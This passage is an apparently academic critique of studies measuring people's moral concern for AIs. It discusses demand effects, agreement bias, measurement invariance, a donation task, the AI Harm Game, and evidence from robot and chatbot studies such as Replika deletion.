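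This is a good defence of using the method to study how people react to descriptions of AI. Many people will probably first meet the claim that an AI can feel in a news story or a company's announcement, which is similar to reading about Corion. The method is less suited to predicting how people will treat an AI that they use every day. The Corion text states that the assistant feels pleasure, and participants don't have to decide whether to believe it. With a real chatbot, the evidence would be in dispute, and its owner would find it convenient to doubt that it feels. People may be much less generous to an AI that possibly feels than to one that certainly does.

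Participants may also give the answers they think the researchers want (a demand effect). Researchers can test for this directly by telling one random group that they expect high scores and another that they expect low ones. If the two groups answer alike, participants' guesses about the hypothesis probably have little effect on their answers. Pauketat and colleagues say they report every manipulation they used, but they don't report this one.

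The researchers took some precautions. They advertised a "Social Science Study" to avoid attracting people with strong views on AI. By contrast, Banks advertised a survey about "how robots might experience the world", which suggests that robots might have experiences. In the last Corion experiment, the researchers also removed the words "autonomy" and "sentience" from the descriptions. This should have made the hypothesis a little harder to guess, and the effects on both moral scales remained. But participants still read at some length that Corion had moods, so removing the two words can't have done much to hide the hypothesis.

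The pattern of results makes a large demand effect seem unlikely. Participants eager to please should have confirmed the researchers' prediction by being most generous to the Corion with both capacities, but participants were not clearly more generous to it than to the Corion that was only sentient. Eager participants might also have become more supportive of bans after reading about an autonomous AI, but support did not rise. However, the moral effects are themselves small, and if only one participant in ten raised her answers by three points to be helpful, the group's average would rise by 0.3.

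Some studies that use hypothetical cases include a question that can check whether participants accept the premise. Participants in *Anti Robot Speciesism* read that humans had created a robot "indistinguishable from humans, both physically and mentally". They then rated, from 0 to 100, whether it would understand when it was being harmed. The researchers used this rating as part of a measure of the robot's perceived capacity to comprehend harm. It could also be used to check acceptance of the premise, because a robot with a mind just like a human's would understand. Anyone who answers 20 has not accepted the premise, so their moral answers are not about the robot described.

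Hypothetical questions can also bring out views that people would not state directly. In the study by Banks, participants watched a video of one of three robots, which looked like a human, a spider or a machine. All three were called Ray and introduced themselves in the same words. Participants then described moral and immoral ways people might treat robots, such as damaging their bodies, corrupting their information, affirming that they were persons and worshipping them as gods.

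Banks asked for stories about treatment, so the answers show what people can imagine but not how many believe that a robot can be wronged. Banks also notes that people often will not openly grant robots the moral status they grant humans, even when they judge the behaviour of both similarly. If so, responses to direct statements, such as those on the two short scales, may understate people's moral reactions to robots, while vivid stories may overstate them.

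### Agreement and unformed opinions

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. On both short scales, agreeing always counts as more concern for AI, so these people get high scores whatever they think. Pauketat and Anthis reverse-scored all three scope-of-justice answers, but this doesn't remove the problem because the statements are all still worded in the same direction.

Adding statements that deny AIs any claim to fairness would guard against respondents' tendency to agree with whatever they read. Suppose a respondent's considered view is a 3, but she rates every statement one point too high. She answers 4 to "considerations of fairness apply to AIs". She should answer 5 to the opposite statement but answers 6, which becomes 2 when reversed. The two scores average 3, which matches her considered view.

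Agreement bias could plausibly explain part of the very high correlations between scope of justice, policy support and activism, since people express concern by agreeing on all three. It can't explain why people who score high on substratism exclude AIs. Most of the substratism statements say that artificial beings matter less, so someone who agrees with everything would score high on both substratism and including AIs. Agreement bias would therefore have weakened the observed negative relation.

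Many people may also have no settled opinion to report. A high Cronbach's alpha doesn't rule this out, because someone who forms an opinion on the spot can apply it consistently to the next five statements. To find out whether the opinion lasts, researchers would need to ask the same people again some weeks later. Pauketat and Anthis surveyed each person once, and the Corion experiments deliberately used new people each time, so neither paper shows how stable anyone's score is. If scores changed a lot from month to month, researchers couldn't reasonably expect them to predict behaviour.

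### When the same score means different things

A scale has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Without it, two groups with the same attitude can get different scores.

Suppose two people care equally about AIs and give identical answers to five of the six moral-treatment statements. One pictures a humanoid robot and answers 5 to the statement that physically damaging robots and AIs without their consent is wrong. The other pictures a chatbot, which has no body to damage, and answers 2. Their scores differ by half a point, more than the sentience text changed moral-treatment scores in the second Corion experiment. If the public had pictured humanoids in 2021 and chatbots in 2026, the average could have fallen by half a point without anyone caring less.

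In the usual statistical model, the expected answer to a statement is

*answer = baseline + loading × attitude*

A statement's loading is how strongly the answer depends on the attitude, and its baseline reflects how easy the statement is to agree with for other reasons. In the example, picturing a chatbot lowers the baseline of the statement about damage. Researchers first check that the statements form the same dimension in both groups. They then test whether the loadings are equal and whether the baselines are equal. They need equal loadings to compare how the attitude relates to other things, and equal baselines as well to compare averages. If only one statement fails, they can let its baseline differ between the groups or leave the statement out.

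Random assignment does not guarantee invariance, because the text participants read can change what a statement means to them. Someone who has just read that Corion can feel may take "torturing" literally for the first time. Her higher score would then partly reflect a new understanding of the statement. The Corion paper reports factor analyses of perceived mind, autonomy and sentience, but no test of invariance for the moral scales.

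The conjoint experiment found clear differences when the descriptions specified an AI's body or purpose, and people would very likely answer differently about a robot vacuum cleaner than about an exact digital copy of a human brain. There is some evidence that the label alone matters little. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* reports that Lima and colleagues found no difference in 2020 between the rights people attributed to "robots" and to "AIs", though both words may have brought the same metal figure to mind at the time.

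Pauketat and Anthis defend asking about AIs as a single group. They argue that people react to AIs as a social group, much as they react to human outgroups, and that answers about the whole group could inform laws for all AIs, as the idea of animal welfare has informed laws for animals. The comparison with animals also shows the weakness of the approach, because an average rating of concern for "animals" that combined dogs with mosquitoes would be little help to anyone drafting an animal welfare law.

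Comparisons between countries face the same problem. Harris and Anthis mention that in 2010 the Japanese city of Nanto added Paro, a seal-shaped care robot, to a household registry. Theorists trace techno-animism, one of the strongest predictors of inclusion in the American survey, partly to Shinto beliefs. Japan also has a traditional ceremony for thanking broken sewing needles. Someone who grew up with it could sincerely agree that robots deserve respect without thinking that anyone can wrong a robot or a needle. If Japanese respondents scored higher than Americans, researchers would need to rule out this explanation before concluding that the Japanese moral circle is wider.

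Survey respondents change over time, as do AI systems. In the first Corion experiment, 12% of participants worked with AI, and in the fourth, 24% did. Even on the same platform and with the same wording, the later participants as a group had different experience with AI.

### What people did with two dollars

All these problems concern survey answers, but Pauketat and Anthis also observed behaviour in the 2022 survey. After the attitude questions, each participant could keep a $2 bonus or give any part of it to one of five organisations the researchers described as helping to reduce the suffering of nonhumans.

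Participants gave away $0.29 on average, about 15% of the bonus, with a standard deviation of $0.53. Since nobody could give less than $0, such a wide spread around a low average suggests that most people gave little or nothing and a few gave a lot.

People who were more willing to include AIs in the scope of justice gave slightly more. Someone who scored one point higher on the scale gave about five cents more on average. The correlation was .15 (95% confidence interval about .03 to .26), so scope of justice accounted for about 2% of the variance in gifts. All the predictors in the study together explained 19% of that variance, compared with 70% of the variance in scope-of-justice scores. The standard correction for using so many predictors would reduce the 19% to about 9%.

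The donation task is too weak a test to show that people who say they would make sacrifices for AIs don't mean it, because it gave them almost no way to make one. The two organisations that received the most donations were Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund, and the strongest predictor of giving was a diet that restricts animal products. Someone who would happily share resources with a robot but has no particular interest in farm animals or wildlife therefore had less reason to donate their bonus than a vegetarian who regards robots as tools.

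The other three choices did not solve this problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering try to prevent suffering in the long-term future, which could include AI suffering, but participants unfamiliar with them might not know that. The Future of Life Institute is better known for trying to protect people from dangerous technologies. Attitudes generally predict behaviour best when both concern the same thing, but most of the money here went to animals, while the attitude concerned machines.

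The weakness of the test also makes it hard to interpret the small correlation that did appear. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that moral consideration may generalise from animals to AIs, or the other way round. But generous people may give more to any charity and also be readier to say they would make sacrifices. A charity for humans on the list would have helped to separate these explanations, as would a second decision about an organisation that works only on AI welfare, with a short explanation of what it does.

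### Paying people to harm a chatbot

Researchers can also let people act on an AI directly. *Reluctance to Harm AI* explored how people respond when an AI says it can suffer. In the study, 394 people from Prolific played an economic game with ChatGPT-4 in which they could "harm" it for a small reward or refrain.

*Moral Concern for AI* used a three-round version, the AI Harm Game, with 498 Americans and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In each round, participants could earn a small bonus by harming the AI, which then vividly simulated suffering. If they refrained, it expressed gratitude. Participants were generally sceptical that AIs can suffer, but they harmed the AI in only 1.4 of the three rounds on average, so they gave up the bonus slightly more than half the time.

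This may still be compatible with the argument that people care only about what they think can feel. A participant who thinks there is a 5% chance that the AI suffers can call herself sceptical and still decide not to risk causing suffering for a few cents. Five per cent was also the public's median estimate for 2024 in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues. Her restraint would be moral consideration under uncertainty, which no statement on the two short scales covers.

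Other participants may have refrained without any concern for the AI. A vivid description of agony is unpleasant to read, even in a novel, and some people would accept a small loss to avoid it. Some may have wanted to think well of themselves or to make a good impression on the researchers. Curiosity could have had the opposite effect, leading people to press the harmful option once just to see what the chatbot would write.

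Whether 1.4 rounds is low also depends on how people would choose if no harm were involved. If people still declined the bonus in one round out of three when the harmful option produced only a dull error message, most of what looks like concern for the AI would have another cause. A useful comparison would pay participants the same bonus for making a chatbot write an equally harrowing passage about a fictional character. Participants who care about the AI itself should be more willing to do that than to harm the AI, while those who merely dislike reading about pain should be equally reluctant to do either.

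The size of the bonus also matters, because people who refuse a few cents to avoid harming a chatbot might accept $50. The amount at which they change their minds would give researchers a rough monetary measure of their concern. It would also measure the willingness to make personal sacrifices, which one scope-of-justice statement describes, more directly than any rating from 1 to 7.

### Switching off, stepping in and saying goodbye

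Later summaries of research on how people treat robots sometimes describe imagined conduct as if it were real. For example, Pauketat writes that humans in one study protected social robots from painful electric shocks. The description matches the study by Wang and Krumhuber, whose participants only imagined the shocks.

In other studies, participants did have a robot in front of them. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* cites work by Bartneck and colleagues in which people hesitated more before switching off an agreeable robot than a disagreeable one. In another experiment by the same group, people told to destroy a robot did so less vigorously if it behaved intelligently. That result may reflect reluctance to break something that looks expensive. Expense explains the hesitation less well, because being agreeable doesn't make a robot worth more and switching it off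 doesn't damage it. But a pause of some seconds could just be politeness, since people also find it awkward to cut short a friendly conversation.

Bystanders sometimes intervene to protect a robot. Banks reviews studies in which they were more likely to do so when other robots nearby expressed sadness at the abuse, or when the victim fought back. Concern for the owner's property may explain why people intervene at all, but not why they intervene more often when other robots look sad, since the owner's loss is the same either way. The bystanders may have seen the sadness as a sign that the victim could suffer, or they may have looked to the other robots for how to behave, as people often look to each other in an emergency.

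Fair treatment can also have mixed motives. Banks cites a study in which people were more likely to cheat, by disregarding instructions, when a robot had a neutral personality than when it was friendly or authoritarian. People may be honest with a friendly robot because they like it, while honesty towards an authoritarian one looks more like obedience. A researcher who only counted the cheating could not tell these motives apart. People can also treat robots badly, and Banks mentions the physical abuse of hitchBOT, a robot that travelled by asking strangers for lifts.

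Users can delete a companion chatbot, though they can't physically attack it. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* cites a 2022 study of one such chatbot, Replika, in which users described feeling guilty about causing its "death" when they deleted the app. Some also felt guilty that they could not give their Replika enough emotional support.

Guilt is better evidence of moral consideration than grief, because a user who feels guilty about deleting her chatbot thinks, at least for a moment, that she has wronged somebody. Grief requires only that she has lost something herself, as she would if a favourite café closed. The study can't show how common this guilt is, because people who delete the app without guilt have little reason to describe the experience. Guilt may also conflict with a user's considered opinion. She could feel terrible about deleting her Replika but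 believe that it felt nothing, and so score low on both scales.

Users' protests when a company withdraws a chatbot are harder to interpret. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after many users objected. Some had grown attached to the older model, and others had built their work around it. Even the attached users may have objected because they wanted to keep a companion, rather than because they thought the model had an interest in continuing to exist.

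### Attitudes and conduct in the same people

Two of these studies recorded both attitudes and behaviour, but neither tested whether the short scales predict how people treat AI. The 2022 survey compared scope-of-justice scores with donations that went mostly to animal charities. Participants in the AI Harm Game treated an AI more gently than their beliefs about AI suffering might suggest, but those beliefs are not judgements about fairness.

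Researchers could close this gap by giving the nine statements to several hundred people and inviting them to play the Harm Game a month later. The delay would make people less likely to play kindly just to be consistent with their answers. Half would play the version in which a fictional character suffers. If high scorers spared the chatbot more often than low scorers, but were no more reluctant to make it write about the character's pain, the scales would be measuring something that affects how people treat AI. If people who answered 1 to every statement spared the chatbot as often as everyone else, their restraint would need another explanation.
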